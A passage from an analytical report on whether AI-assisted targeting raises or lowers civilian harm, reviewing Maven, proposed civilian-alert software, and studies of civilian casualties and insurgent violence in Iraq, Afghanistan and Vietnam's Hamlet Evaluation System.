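Lewis also co-wrote the most detailed case on the other side, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), for the US research organisation CNA. The paper draws on an analysis of several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. It examines how such harm happens and where software could prevent it. Sometimes forces mistake civilians for the enemy, and sometimes they attack a real target without noticing the civilians beside it. Guided bombs don't help with the first problem, because the mistake lies in the choice of target.

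Their four main proposals are easy to picture with the rocket truck from the previous section, parked beside a workshop in a town.

A passer-by may walk towards the truck just before the strike. Operators concentrating on the target can miss this, so the software would monitor the surrounding area and send an alert when anyone enters it.

The casualty estimate may also be out of date. Suppose staff based it on a morning photograph of an empty yard, and by evening three cars are parked outside the workshop. Software could compare the morning photograph with an evening one and flag the cars as a sign that people have arrived.

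If the truck drives off, the drone's crew may lose sight of it behind a building and start following a similar civilian truck on the other side. Lewis and Ilachinski call this a miscorrelation. Software could detect that the crew is now following a different vehicle.

Finally, AI could alert operators to a red cross or red crescent on a nearby roof that nobody has noticed. The alert would make someone look again before firing, though it would not prove that the building is protected, since a site can lose its protection and fighters sometimes misuse the symbols.

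These tasks are more modest than Lavender's. An alert for passers-by only has to detect a person, not judge whether they belong to an armed group. Its false alarms are also less harmful, because they delay a strike, whereas a false alarm from a target-finding model can put an innocent object on a target list. Developers can therefore make the alert very sensitive, up to the point where its users lose patience and disconnect it, as the operators in Somalia did with Maven.

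In the identity, such tools reduce the harm per strike, and they also reduce the number of strikes when an alert leads a commander to call one off. Lewis and Ilachinski applied them to a strike in Kabul, where a US drone killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal, and concluded that the tools might have prevented it. In a post quoted by Kraus, a member of the Maven team claimed that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google, one of Maven's first contractors, had not delayed AI for drone video. US forces did not use Maven in that strike, so his claim is speculative.

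Lewis had already complained in the paper that militaries rarely ask for such features. He and Ilachinski add there that armed forces bought even precision weapons to hit enemy targets more effectively. Similarly, according to an Inside Story review of Manson's book, Maven's creators mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties.

### What tests have found

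By 2022, Australia's armed forces had run field experiments on recognising protected symbols, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that these showed the function to be useful. The most striking result for civilian alerts comes from Maven. US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the Maven team ran its software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. This is the kind of help Lewis and Ilachinski had in mind, but it is one clip, replayed after a human had already spotted the shepherd, and the account doesn't include how many false alarms the software would have raised in an ordinary day's video.

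Many of Maven's early detections were wrong. In Afghanistan in 2018, its models labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Models with a success rate of 70 per cent there dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. A system that alerts operators to civilians would probably make similar errors, and one that misses people could be worse than none if operators assume that an area is clear because they received no alert.

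More recently, Palantir has built tools to reduce civilian casualties. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one that makes operators search the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The search always includes the No Strike List, a global register of civilian sites, and customers can add other data. A related program uses AI to look for signs of civilians in photographs, social media posts and reports from aid workers. Palantir demonstrated the software at an exhibition in June 2025, but the demonstration did not show that it has spared any civilians in the field.

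They also depend on the organisation that uses them. The customer chooses the search radius, the additional data and the number of checks, so a hurried commander can choose a small radius and a single check. Old data is another weakness. According to the Arms Control Association, US officials blamed outdated maps for a strike on an Iranian school.

Better protection of civilians could lead to more strikes. David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air war in Afghanistan, told the magazine that planners fighting Islamic State in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target, because the rules for some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Software that quickly provided such assurance would let commanders approve strikes they now delay or abandon. Those extra strikes do little harm if the assurance is justified, but if it is only partly justified,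 total harm could rise even as harm per strike falls, as in the invented army's case.

### How to tell which view is right

Nobody can yet say whether AI has raised or lowered total civilian harm in any war. It could plausibly do either. The case at Barisha suggests that it may raise harm, while a clip of a shepherd suggests that it may lower it. Better evidence would have to measure both the number of strikes and the harm per strike.

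Measuring how AI affects civilian harm requires at least a record of whether AI contributed to each strike and what it did, since software that proposes targets should have very different effects from software that checks for passers-by. The US military says it has no such record. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said Maven had helped to identify targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When reporters for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the official had described.

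The necessary data may still exist. In her interview with Hendrix, Manson said people involved with these systems had told her that every piece of data in them is tagged and that investigators can trace it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has also created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products.

With those records, researchers could compare sites that received Maven at different times. It reached more than 60 sites in 2018, and some must have received it before others. Researchers could measure the change in strikes and deaths at sites that had just started using Maven against the change over the same months at sites still waiting for it under the same rules of engagement. A general loosening of the rules, like the one in Somalia, would affect both groups and so would not distort the comparison. If AI protects civilians, deaths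 per strike should fall at the new sites by more than the break-even amount. If the critics are right, the number of strikes should rise by enough to outweigh any fall in deaths per strike. If neither changes, the software made little difference.

The comparison would be misleading if the Pentagon sent Maven first to places that were about to become more dangerous for civilians anyway. Manson reports that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less fuss, and commanders may also take more risks where mistakes attract little attention.

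An experiment could avoid that problem by repeating the shepherd test with hundreds of clips. Researchers could mix archived video of strikes that unexpectedly killed civilians with video of strikes that harmed no one, and ask analysts to review the clips as if the strikes were still pending. A random half of the analysts would receive civilian alerts. Comparing the two groups would show how many more civilians the analysts with alerts noticed and how many sound strikes the alerts delayed. But the experiment would measure only the harm per strike, because analysts in a laboratory don't decide how many targets an army attacks with the time it saves.

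The Pentagon has been moving away from collecting such evidence and, according to the Brennan Center, has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess risks to civilians. In 2025, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in Somalia. It launched at least 104 air strikes there in the first eleven months of 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*), compared with the 153 that Airwars counted in the two years after Maven arrived.

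## How civilian deaths raised insurgent violence in Iraq and Afghanistan

Researchers know much more about what tends to happen after armies kill civilians than about how AI affects the number killed. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US-led forces logged the time and place of more than 200,000 violent incidents. Researchers later compared these logs with records of civilian harm in each district and found that insurgent attacks tended to rise after foreign troops harmed civilians, within weeks in Iraq and over several months in Afghanistan. This supports the third link of the chain, though estimates of how many extra attacks followed differ enormously.

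### What limits an insurgency

Insurgents cannot attack as often as they like. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, model their violence as the output of two inputs. One is labour (*l*), the supply of people willing to fight, and the other is organisational capital (*c*), which covers money, weapons and the organisation itself. Government forces and their allies then destroy part of what the group could have produced. That part grows with their force levels (*f*), meaning troops relative to population, and with information (*i*), the share of useful knowledge about the insurgents that civilians pass on. A simple equation with these properties is

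*V* = (1 − *f* × *i*) × *l*ᵃ × *c*¹⁻ᵃ

where *V* is the number of attacks, *f* and *i* run from 0 to 1, and the exponent *a*, also between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to capital.

Suppose a group could carry out 100 attacks a month if nobody interfered, and civilians share half of what they know with the troops (*i* = 0.5). The group carries out 90 attacks in a province with few troops (*f* = 0.2) and 60 in one with many (*f* = 0.8). Then soldiers kill several civilians. If the neighbours share less, so that *i* falls to 0.4, attacks rise by two in the first province and eight in the second. If relatives of the dead join the insurgents instead, raising the group's potential to 110 attacks, attacks rise by nine in the first province and six in the second.

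Losing information therefore does the most damage where there are many troops to act on it, while new recruits matter most where troops are few. Troop levels were much higher in Iraq than in Afghanistan, so the model predicts that insurgent violence would depend more on information in Iraq and more on recruits in Afghanistan.

Condra and colleagues distinguish four effects that civilian harm can have. One is the information effect, in which civilians tell troops less after troops kill civilians and more after insurgents do. Because a tip can lead to a raid almost at once, insurgent attacks should soon rise in the first case and fall in the second.

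The revenge and propaganda effects both work through *l*. The new fighters are the victims' relatives, friends and neighbours in the revenge effect, and people who have only heard about the deaths and turned against the government or its foreign allies in the propaganda effect. In both cases, an insurgent group needs time to absorb its recruits.

The capacity effect lowers violence. Troops accept more risk to civilians when a target is valuable, so civilian deaths may coincide with the loss of an insurgent leader or a weapons store, which reduces *c* until the group replaces what it lost. This can hide a backlash. If a strike kills a bomb-maker and the family next door, attacks might stay level for two weeks because the two effects cancel out.

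The table sets out what each effect predicts after counterinsurgents harm civilians.

| Effect | When attacks change | Where they change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Up within about two weeks | The same district and perhaps its neighbours |
| Revenge | Up, mainly over two to three months | The same district only |
| Propaganda | Up over two to three months | Other districts as well |
| Capacity | Down for up to two weeks, then back to normal | The same district only |

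### Iraq, week by week

Condra and Shapiro tracked attacks and civilian deaths in each of Iraq's 104 districts every week from February 2004 to February 2009. They counted attacks using significant activity reports, or SIGACTs, the Coalition military's records of violent incidents. After they removed attacks aimed at civilians or rival groups, 168,730 remained. They took civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit group that compiles media, hospital and morgue reports. They separated civilians killed by the Coalition from those killed by insurgents during attacks on troops or government targets, and put sectarian murders in a third category.

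The difficulty is that heavy fighting produces both civilian deaths and further attacks, so the two would rise together even if nobody reacted to the deaths. Condra and Shapiro therefore compared changes instead of levels:

Δ*a* (this week) = *β* × Δ*k* (last week) + *γ* × Δ*n* (last week) + controls

Here Δ*a* is the change in attacks per 100,000 people, and Δ*k* and Δ*n* are the changes in the number of civilians killed by the Coalition and by insurgents. Comparing changes removes permanent differences between districts, such as their politics. The controls include the average trend among districts of the same sect in each half-year.

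They also assumed that, once these trends are accounted for, the number of civilians who die in a given week is largely a matter of chance. A bullet might ricochet into a house, or somebody might be walking past a window when a bomb goes off. The data fit this assumption fairly well. The correlation between one week's attacks in a district and the next week's was 0.95, but for civilians killed by the Coalition it was only 0.04.

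By this method, each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted 0.0027 more attacks per 100,000 people the following week, while each civilian killed by insurgents predicted 0.017 fewer.

*Online Supporting Evidence for “Who Takes the Blame”*, the article's supplement, reports a placebo test that checks whether some hidden trend explains the result. Next week's deaths cannot cause this week's attacks, so if the two are correlated, something else must be driving both. When Condra and Shapiro used future deaths in place of past ones, the Coalition figure fell from 0.0027 to 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test is less informative about deaths caused by insurgents, because its margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one estimated from past deaths. A separate check gave some reason to suspect that Coalition troops killed more civilians when they expected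 attacks, but this evidence weakened when Condra and Shapiro left out 693 unusual district-weeks.

They then used a second method, matching. They grouped district-weeks with a similar recent history, defined as a similar average rate of attacks over five weeks and the same pattern of rises and falls. Within each group they compared what happened after weeks with more and fewer civilian deaths, reasoning that the troops probably faced similar pressures and took similar care. Each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.24. The increase lasted between two and five weeks. The fall in attacks after insurgents killed civilians was no longer statistically significant.

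### A sixtyfold gap

The two estimates for the Coalition differ by a factor of about sixty. The median Coalition incident killed two civilians, and the average district had about 277,000 people. On the matched estimate, such an incident led to about 0.9 extra attacks the following week, compared with a district average of about six. On the regression estimate, it led to 0.015, or one extra attack for every 67 incidents. The estimate an army accepted would determine whether it had a strong military reason to avoid killing civilians or could almost ignore the effect.

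Condra and Shapiro caution that the methods differ and use different samples, since matching discards many district-weeks. One extreme week probably also explains much of the gap. According to the supplement, the Coalition killed at least 655 civilians in a single mixed district that week. The standard deviation reported there implies that this week alone accounts for about half the variance in Coalition killings across all 27,456 district-weeks.

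This kind of regression fits a straight line, so the 655th death has the same estimated effect as the first. At 0.16 attacks per death, 655 deaths would have produced 105 extra attacks per 100,000 people in a week, about 25 times the average for mixed districts. No insurgent group could have increased its attacks that much, so the extreme week makes the fitted line almost flat. In the matched comparison, the same week could distort only the result for its own small matched group.

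Another result in the supplement fits this explanation. Condra and Shapiro added a variable to the regression for whether the Coalition had killed any civilians that week. Attacks rose by 0.11 per 100,000 people after weeks with a killing, against 0.37 in the equivalent matched comparison. This reduces the gap between the regression and matched estimates from sixtyfold to about threefold, although the margin of error around 0.11 includes both zero and 0.37.

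The matched figure is therefore probably the better guide to an ordinary incident that kills one or two people, but it is uncertain. The regression result for the Coalition lost its statistical significance when Condra and Shapiro gave larger districts more weight, when they used the logarithm of deaths, and when they allowed for attacks in neighbouring districts. It also disappeared when they averaged attacks over the following month. In an earlier draft of their study, which Condra and colleagues cite, the estimated effect was 0.038, between the two published estimates. There is much better evidence that attacks rose than there is for the size of the increase.

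### Which districts reacted

In their abstract, Condra and Shapiro write that mixed districts did not react against the Coalition and that Sunni districts did not react against the insurgents. Their tables contradict the first claim. The figures below are changes in attacks per 100,000 people for each civilian killed, with asterisks marking statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Districts | Killed by Coalition, regression | Killed by Coalition, matched | Killed by insurgents, regression |
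|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni | +0.027 | +0.378* | −0.032 |
| Mixed | +0.003* | +0.160* | −0.018* |
| Shia | −0.011 | not reported | −0.006 |
| Kurdish | −0.069 | not reported | −0.022 |

Mixed districts reacted against both sides. The matched figure for these districts may be a copying error, because it and its confidence interval are identical to those for the whole country, but the regression result is in the same direction.

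In Sunni districts the reaction against the Coalition was larger but less consistent. It became statistically significant in the regression too when Condra and Shapiro excluded incidents in which both sides had killed civilians, perhaps because blame was clearer in the remaining incidents. Sunni districts showed no reliable reaction against insurgents, whom many people there supported.

Condra and Shapiro think mixed districts reacted because neither side's militias fully controlled them. People who wanted to inform were harder to intimidate, and more residents had loyalties that could shift. The effect also came from the more urban half of the country. A city street has more witnesses than a village, and insurgents find it harder to work out which of them informed.

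The types of attack that increased support the same explanation. Shootings and roadside bombings became more frequent after the Coalition killed civilians. Insurgents risk being seen when they carry out either kind of attack, especially when they have to dig a bomb into a road. Rocket and mortar attacks, which crews can launch from far away, fell very slightly, and suicide attacks did not change. If people had simply been angrier and demanded retaliation, insurgents could easily have retaliated with rockets.

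Another objection to the idea that insurgents were satisfying a public demand for revenge is that they would have had to be holding back attacks before the deaths. Condra and Shapiro doubt that they usually were. This argument does not rule out the slower revenge effect, in which relatives of the dead join the insurgency and fight months later. A study of week-to-week changes could easily miss that effect.

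### Fewer calls to the tip line

Condra and Shapiro had to infer the information effect from attacks because the US military classified its records of tips. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) could observe it directly. They obtained charts from military briefings through freedom of information requests and used software to extract the weekly number of tips from each chart. The charts covered 13 of Iraq's 18 provinces from June 2007 to mid-2008.

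Many of the tips came through a national hotline that Iraqis could call anonymously. It received more than 5,000 calls a day, but according to an internal US document, three in four were harassment or death threats. Shaver and Shapiro therefore used only tips that Coalition and Iraqi operators had judged useful. The median was 24 such tips per province per week.

Each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted about 0.8 fewer useful tips in the following week, and each civilian killed by insurgents predicted about 0.5 more. These figures come from the January 2016 draft of a study published in 2021. Leaving out any one province did not change the direction of either result. A placebo test that used future deaths in place of past ones produced only one statistically significant estimate out of twelve.

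This is the best direct evidence that Iraqis withheld information after the Coalition killed civilians. The loss was modest: an incident with two deaths would reduce tips in a typical province by one or two out of 24, and the busiest provinces received so many that the drop would be hardly noticeable. But tips vary greatly in value, and a weekly count doesn't show how valuable the missing ones were. One tip led troops to two roadside bombs near Kirkuk, and another to a bomb factory in western Iraq with canisters of chlorine and barrels of nitric acid.

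Shaver and Shapiro expected the Coalition to lose more for each civilian it killed than the insurgents would, because acting on anger at the insurgents was riskier. People angry with the Coalition could stay silent, as most Iraqis did anyway, but those angry with the insurgents had to make a call, and insurgents at a checkpoint might find the number in the phone's log and kill the caller. The estimates of 0.8 and 0.5 fit this reasoning, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16).

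### Afghanistan, month by month

For Afghanistan, Condra and colleagues used data collected by the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). Between January 2009 and March 2010, ISAF recorded 4,077 civilians killed or wounded in 2,118 incidents. Insurgents caused more than 86 per cent of these casualties. The Iraqi figures cover deaths only.

The researchers divided the period into two-week intervals and looked separately for quick and slow reactions. Once they allowed for a district's average violence over the previous six weeks, civilian harm caused by ISAF had no clear effect on short-term changes in attacks, but it predicted a higher average number of roadside bombings in the following weeks. In a matched comparison like the one in Iraq, violence of all kinds rose after ISAF harmed civilians, peaked 14 weeks later and stayed higher for about six months, while harm caused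 by insurgents had no such effect.

Because the rise was slow, Condra and colleagues rejected the information and capacity effects as explanations. To choose between revenge and propaganda, they checked whether harm in one district raised violence in neighbouring districts. They found no clear sign that it did, so they concluded that the main cause was revenge by people close to the victims.

The violent reaction to civilian deaths came almost entirely from majority-Pashtun areas. Condra and colleagues connect this to research on the Pashtun code of honour, under which a man who fails to avenge a wrong may become an outcast. A simpler possible explanation is that Pashtun districts had more than five times as many attacks per person as non-Pashtun ones, so a change in violence would be easier to detect there regardless of the code.

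Some of the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The regressions show a rise only in roadside bombs, not in violent incidents as a whole. Condra and colleagues prefer to count bombs because insurgents nearly always initiate them, whereas ISAF can start a gunfight. This is reasonable, but in one of their placebo tests bombings were also higher *before* ISAF harmed civilians, so troops may have harmed more people in places where the fighting was already getting worse.

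The study's evidence against propaganda is also incomplete, because the regressions subtract the average level of violence across the country in each month. If news of an air strike angered young men all over Afghanistan at once, the subtraction would remove that effect from the results. The study is therefore better evidence against a spillover into neighbouring districts than against propaganda in general. Even the evidence on neighbours is mixed, since an appendix table shows a small rise in bombings in nearby districts after ISAF harmed men.

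Most of the harm also came from events very unlike a planned strike. Air strikes accounted for about 6 per cent of the women and children whom ISAF killed or injured, and road accidents for 16 per cent. Other causes included gunfire, artillery and shootings at checkpoints. Afghans may have reacted differently to a bombed house than to a collision with a convoy, but the study does not separate the two.

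### One extra attack or six

Condra and colleagues give two different figures for the size of the effect. In the abstract of their revised paper, dated October 2010, they write that a typical ISAF incident, with two civilians killed or wounded, led to one additional violent incident in an average district over the next six weeks. In the introduction, they give the figure as six additional incidents. The abstract of their July 2010 version also gives six, so they probably updated the abstract and overlooked the introduction.

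Even one extra attack per typical incident may be too high an estimate. The matched estimate is 0.03 extra attacks for each civilian casualty. Both numbers are measured per 1,000 people, so the ratio also applies to raw counts, and a typical incident with two casualties implies 0.06 extra attacks. If 0.03 is an average per fortnight, the total over six weeks is 0.18. Condra and colleagues also estimate that an incident with ten casualties led to about one extra roadside bombing over two months, or roughly 0.2 for a typical incident.

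The difference matters for the fourth link of the chain, which compares the backlash with the tactical gain. Suppose a strike kills a cell that would have planted three bombs over the next six weeks, but also harms two civilians. If the backlash is six extra attacks, the strike has made the district more dangerous. If it is one attack or a fifth of an attack, the district is safer, at least for those six weeks. The backlash may last months longer than the cell would have, and a count of attacks leaves out all the other harm the deaths cause. But the smaller figures do not support the idea that killing a few civilians usually cancels out the gain from a successful strike.

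### Why the two wars differed

When Condra and colleagues applied the method used for Afghanistan to Iraq, they found no slow rise in violence. They use their model to explain that Iraq's insurgency, which was largely urban and faced many troops, was limited mainly by the risk that someone would inform on it, while Afghanistan's, which was rural and faced fewer troops, was limited mainly by the supply of fighters. This explanation fits both sets of results, but two wars are too few to test it. The wars also differed in terrain, ethnicity and data quality, and the Afghan records covered only 15 months, compared with almost five years for Iraq.

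Later evidence shows that information did matter in Afghanistan. *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) covers 2006 to 2014 and uses declassified records of 97,006 pieces of intelligence gathered from Afghans. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the number of insurgent attacks that harmed civilians was followed by a 12 per cent rise in tips the next week. After weeks with more tips, security forces cleared more roadside bombs, found more weapons and captured more insurgents.

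This evidence qualifies the 2010 conclusion but does not overturn it. Wright and colleagues tried for years to obtain detailed records of harm caused by the government and its allies, but the military did not release them. Their study therefore shows that Afghans informed on insurgents who harmed civilians, but not whether they stopped informing when ISAF harmed civilians. Both findings could also be true under the model, because where troops are scarce, a change in the number of tips may affect violence too little to show up in 15 months of data.

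### Unequal blame

ISAF's officers believed that Afghans judged them more harshly than they judged the Taliban. Its chief spokesman said in 2010 that when ISAF accidentally kills somebody, "you get riots in the streets", whereas a Taliban bombing brings little protest. The 2010 study is consistent with this belief, since only harm caused by ISAF was followed by a rise in attacks.

*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), a survey experiment by Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai, found a similar imbalance in Afghans' attitudes. As Shaver and Shapiro summarise it, people who said ISAF had harmed them supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. People who said the Taliban had harmed them showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant. Harm was not random, so some people who reported harm by ISAF may have disliked it already,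 or lived in places where it fought hardest because the Taliban were popular.

The survey data that Wright and colleagues analysed, from 86,524 interviews in 2013 and 2014, do not show the same imbalance. Afghans who thought the government did too little to avoid harming civilians were about 9 percentage points less likely to say they would very probably report a roadside bomb, while those who thought the insurgents did too little were 11 points more likely.

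Lyall, Blair and Imai asked people what harm they had suffered and whom they supported, while the later survey asked how careful each side was and whether people would report a bomb. Kalyvas's warning against inferring behaviour from attitudes applies here, because someone who supports the Taliban may still not want a bomb outside their house.

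## The scoring algorithm that guided bombing in Vietnam

The studies of Iraq and Afghanistan begin after somebody has been harmed, so they leave out how an army chose its targets. The Vietnam War provides the closest historical test of the whole process, from the metric used to choose targets to the strategic result. From 1970, a computer program graded the security of thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets, planners used the grades to help decide where to bomb, and US and South Vietnamese officials recorded what happened in each hamlet afterwards. Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, and weakened the government the United States was trying to build.

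### How the Hamlet Evaluation System worked

Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford, became US defence secretary in 1961 and filled the Pentagon with analysts who wanted to use data to run the war. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam started the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded the security of hamlets, the clusters of houses that made up a village. At first, US advisers used their own judgement to give each hamlet a letter from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the letters did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective score. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstruct how the new score worked.

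From July 1969, advisers and their South Vietnamese counterparts answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly. They visited hamlets and interviewed residents. In *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors" because their job was to turn what they saw of village life into data a computer could read.

The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels, and scored each group with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives. It started by treating all five grades as equally likely. Then, for each answer, it calculated

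*P*(grade | answer) ∝ *P*(answer | grade) × *P*(grade)

A grade becomes more probable if the answer is common among hamlets with that grade. Suppose one question asks whether the Viet Cong fired on the hamlet last month, and the answer is no. In this invented example, the chance of a "no" is 90 per cent in an A hamlet and 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent in B, C, D and E hamlets. The probabilities of the five grades then become 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent. An A is worth 5 points, a B 4 and so on down to 1 for an E, so the expected score is 3.8. A second reassuring answer with the same probabilities would raise it to 4.2.

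The computer rounded each submodel's score to the nearest whole number and combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, until a single grade remained. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down. Planners received only the final grade for each hamlet.

The probabilities in the formula came from people's opinions. For one submodel, field officers received a survey telling them "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Their estimates varied widely, so the designers discarded the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Large changes in the score tracked real changes in security, but the exact cutoff between an A and a B was arbitrary.

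Planners also considered the military's goals in the region, the safety of friendly forces, the positions of combat battalions and enemy movements. But more than half of air attacks in South Vietnam were not a response to real-time intelligence. Corps commanders planned most attacks in advance to fill a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning an aircraft to a target, and the military shortened this process so that it could approve more flights. The Air Force preferred to measure its performance by the number of flights and the tonnage of bombs dropped. Nothing in the scoring formula rewarded bombing, so the pressure for output came from the organisation, as it does with AI targeting systems today.

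### Two hamlets on either side of a line

Planners sent bombers where they thought the Viet Cong were strong, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would mostly reflect differences that existed before the bombing. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets whose scores fell just above or just below a rounding threshold.

A simplified example in the paper has two hamlets and only two submodels. Both hamlets score 4.7 on the first submodel, which rounds to 5. On the second, one hamlet scores 4.49, which rounds to 4, and the other scores 4.50, which rounds to 5. The program averages the first hamlet's 5 and 4, rounds down and grades it B, while the second hamlet gets an A. The two hamlets are almost identical, but near the cutoff between the grades, a B hamlet had about a 10 per cent chance of being hit in a given month, compared with about 5 per cent for an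 A hamlet. Any later difference between many such pairs is probably due to the extra bombing.

The real calculation used all 19 submodels. The military never saved the unrounded scores, but Dell and Querubin found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. The advisers' answers survived on computer tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM. Dell and Querubin used the tables and answers to recalculate every score and measure how far each hamlet's score was from the nearest rounding threshold.

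Hamlets just below a line had air or artillery strikes near their homes in 5.4 percentage points more months during the next quarter, compared with an average of 28 per cent of months. Over the whole period until US forces withdrew, the difference was 4.4 points, compared with an average of 26 per cent. The effect of bombing on any outcome is then

effect of bombing = difference in outcome ÷ difference in bombing

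This works only if the hamlets on either side of the line were alike before the computer assigned the scores. They had similar prior levels of bombing, Viet Cong activity, schooling and local government, and Viet Cong attacks on troops had been similar as far back as 1964. There were a few exceptions, such as slightly less food other than rice in the hamlets just below a line, but comparing several dozen characteristics will produce some differences by chance.

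A trial run in 1969 provided a placebo test, because the computer calculated the scores but planners did not receive them. Hamlets below a scoring cutoff did not draw more bombing during the trial, whereas they would have if they had differed in some way that planners could see for themselves.

Nobody could easily have moved a hamlet's score across a cutoff on purpose, because the advisers did not know the classified probabilities and the calculation needed one of the most powerful computers in the world. Hamlets that fell below a cutoff did not get more ground operations, naval attacks or development teams in the next quarter, so the score seems to have affected hamlets only through strikes.

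### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin report the effect of moving from no bombing to the sample average, which is strikes in about a quarter of months. The table gives these effects in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
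| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Households in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

Every result went against US aims. The United States wanted a stable non-communist state that could survive without massive American help, and a government that cannot tax its villages or keep their schools open is further from that goal. These outcomes reflect the strategic goal much more directly than the weekly attack counts from Iraq do.

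The sizes of the effects are far less certain than their direction. The share of hamlets with a guerrilla squad differed by only about 4.5 points between the two sides of a line. Dell and Querubin reached 27 points by scaling up a small difference in bombing about sixfold, which assumes that each additional month of strikes does as much damage as the last. If the first bombs did most of the harm, the true effect of average bombing would be different.

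Most of the outcome data come from the Hamlet Evaluation System itself, and advisers might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify a strike, or played it down to show that a strike had worked. Other sources reduce this concern. Military records show more US operations near heavily bombed hamlets as the war went on, and people in hamlets just below a scoring cutoff reported more Viet Cong terrorism to Vietnamese interviewers.

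The results also reflect the insurgents' losses from bombing. If a strike destroyed one guerrilla squad and angry relatives formed another, the data would show no change. An increase in squads therefore means that the insurgents gained more locally than they lost, as the fourth link of the chain requires. Village squads consisted of part-time fighters who lived there, so the increase did not simply come from fighters moving in from elsewhere. Villages within ten kilometres changed little, and any change tended to be in the same direction as in the bombed villages.

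Dell and Querubin measured bombing, not the number of civilians it killed in each hamlet. They infer from other evidence that grievances over dead relatives and ruined homes drove people to the Viet Cong. There is reason to think that many civilians died, since half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, fell more than 447 feet (136 metres) from the target. In interviews with 2,400 defectors and prisoners, the research organisation RAND found that volunteers were more likely than forced recruits to report grievances against the government. Volunteers were also more likely to report economic hardship, so some may have joined because bombing had destroyed their living. The economic effects of bombing look weaker and slower than its effects on security, which favours grievance as the main explanation, but the economic data are poor.

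The comparison also covers only strikes ordered on thin intelligence. When planners had good intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, so those strikes do not affect the estimates. Dell and Querubin think strikes on thin intelligence are most likely when an air force speeds up its campaign without a matching increase in intelligence. The same worry applies to AI-assisted targeting when human review becomes the bottleneck.

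### How bombing led to more bombing

The program recalculated the scores every quarter, which created a feedback loop. When a hamlet's score fell just below a cutoff, planners bombed it more. The bombing strengthened the local Viet Cong, so advisers reported worse security at the end of the quarter. The computer turned their answers into a lower score, which made bombing more likely the next quarter.

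The persistence of the bombing gap is evidence of this loop. Without it, two nearly identical hamlets that ended up on opposite sides of a line by chance would have had about the same odds of falling below it next time, and the gap would have closed quickly. Instead, the gap averaged 4.4 points until the US withdrawal, not much less than the 5.4 points in the first quarter. Planners may also have returned to familiar targets out of habit, but average bombing in a single quarter did immediately lower a hamlet's probability of belonging to the more secure group by 19 percentage points.

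The loop could also make the score look more accurate than it was. Suppose 100 identical hamlets each have a 30 per cent chance of containing a guerrilla squad, and rounding puts half of them in grade A and half in grade B. Extra bombing then raises the chance to 35 per cent in the B hamlets. An analyst who checks the grades three months later will find more guerrillas in the B hamlets and conclude that the grades reflected an existing difference, when the extra bombing had caused it.

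This could happen without anyone acting recklessly. Bombing the places where the enemy is strongest sounds sensible, and each new score gave planners an up-to-date reason to do it. But they had no estimate of how their own strikes had changed the score.

### An earlier study with a weaker instrument

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, had already reached a similar conclusion. They examined about 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969, using pilots' reports to count air attacks within two kilometres of each hamlet. They measured control of each hamlet on a five-point scale, from full government to full insurgent control.

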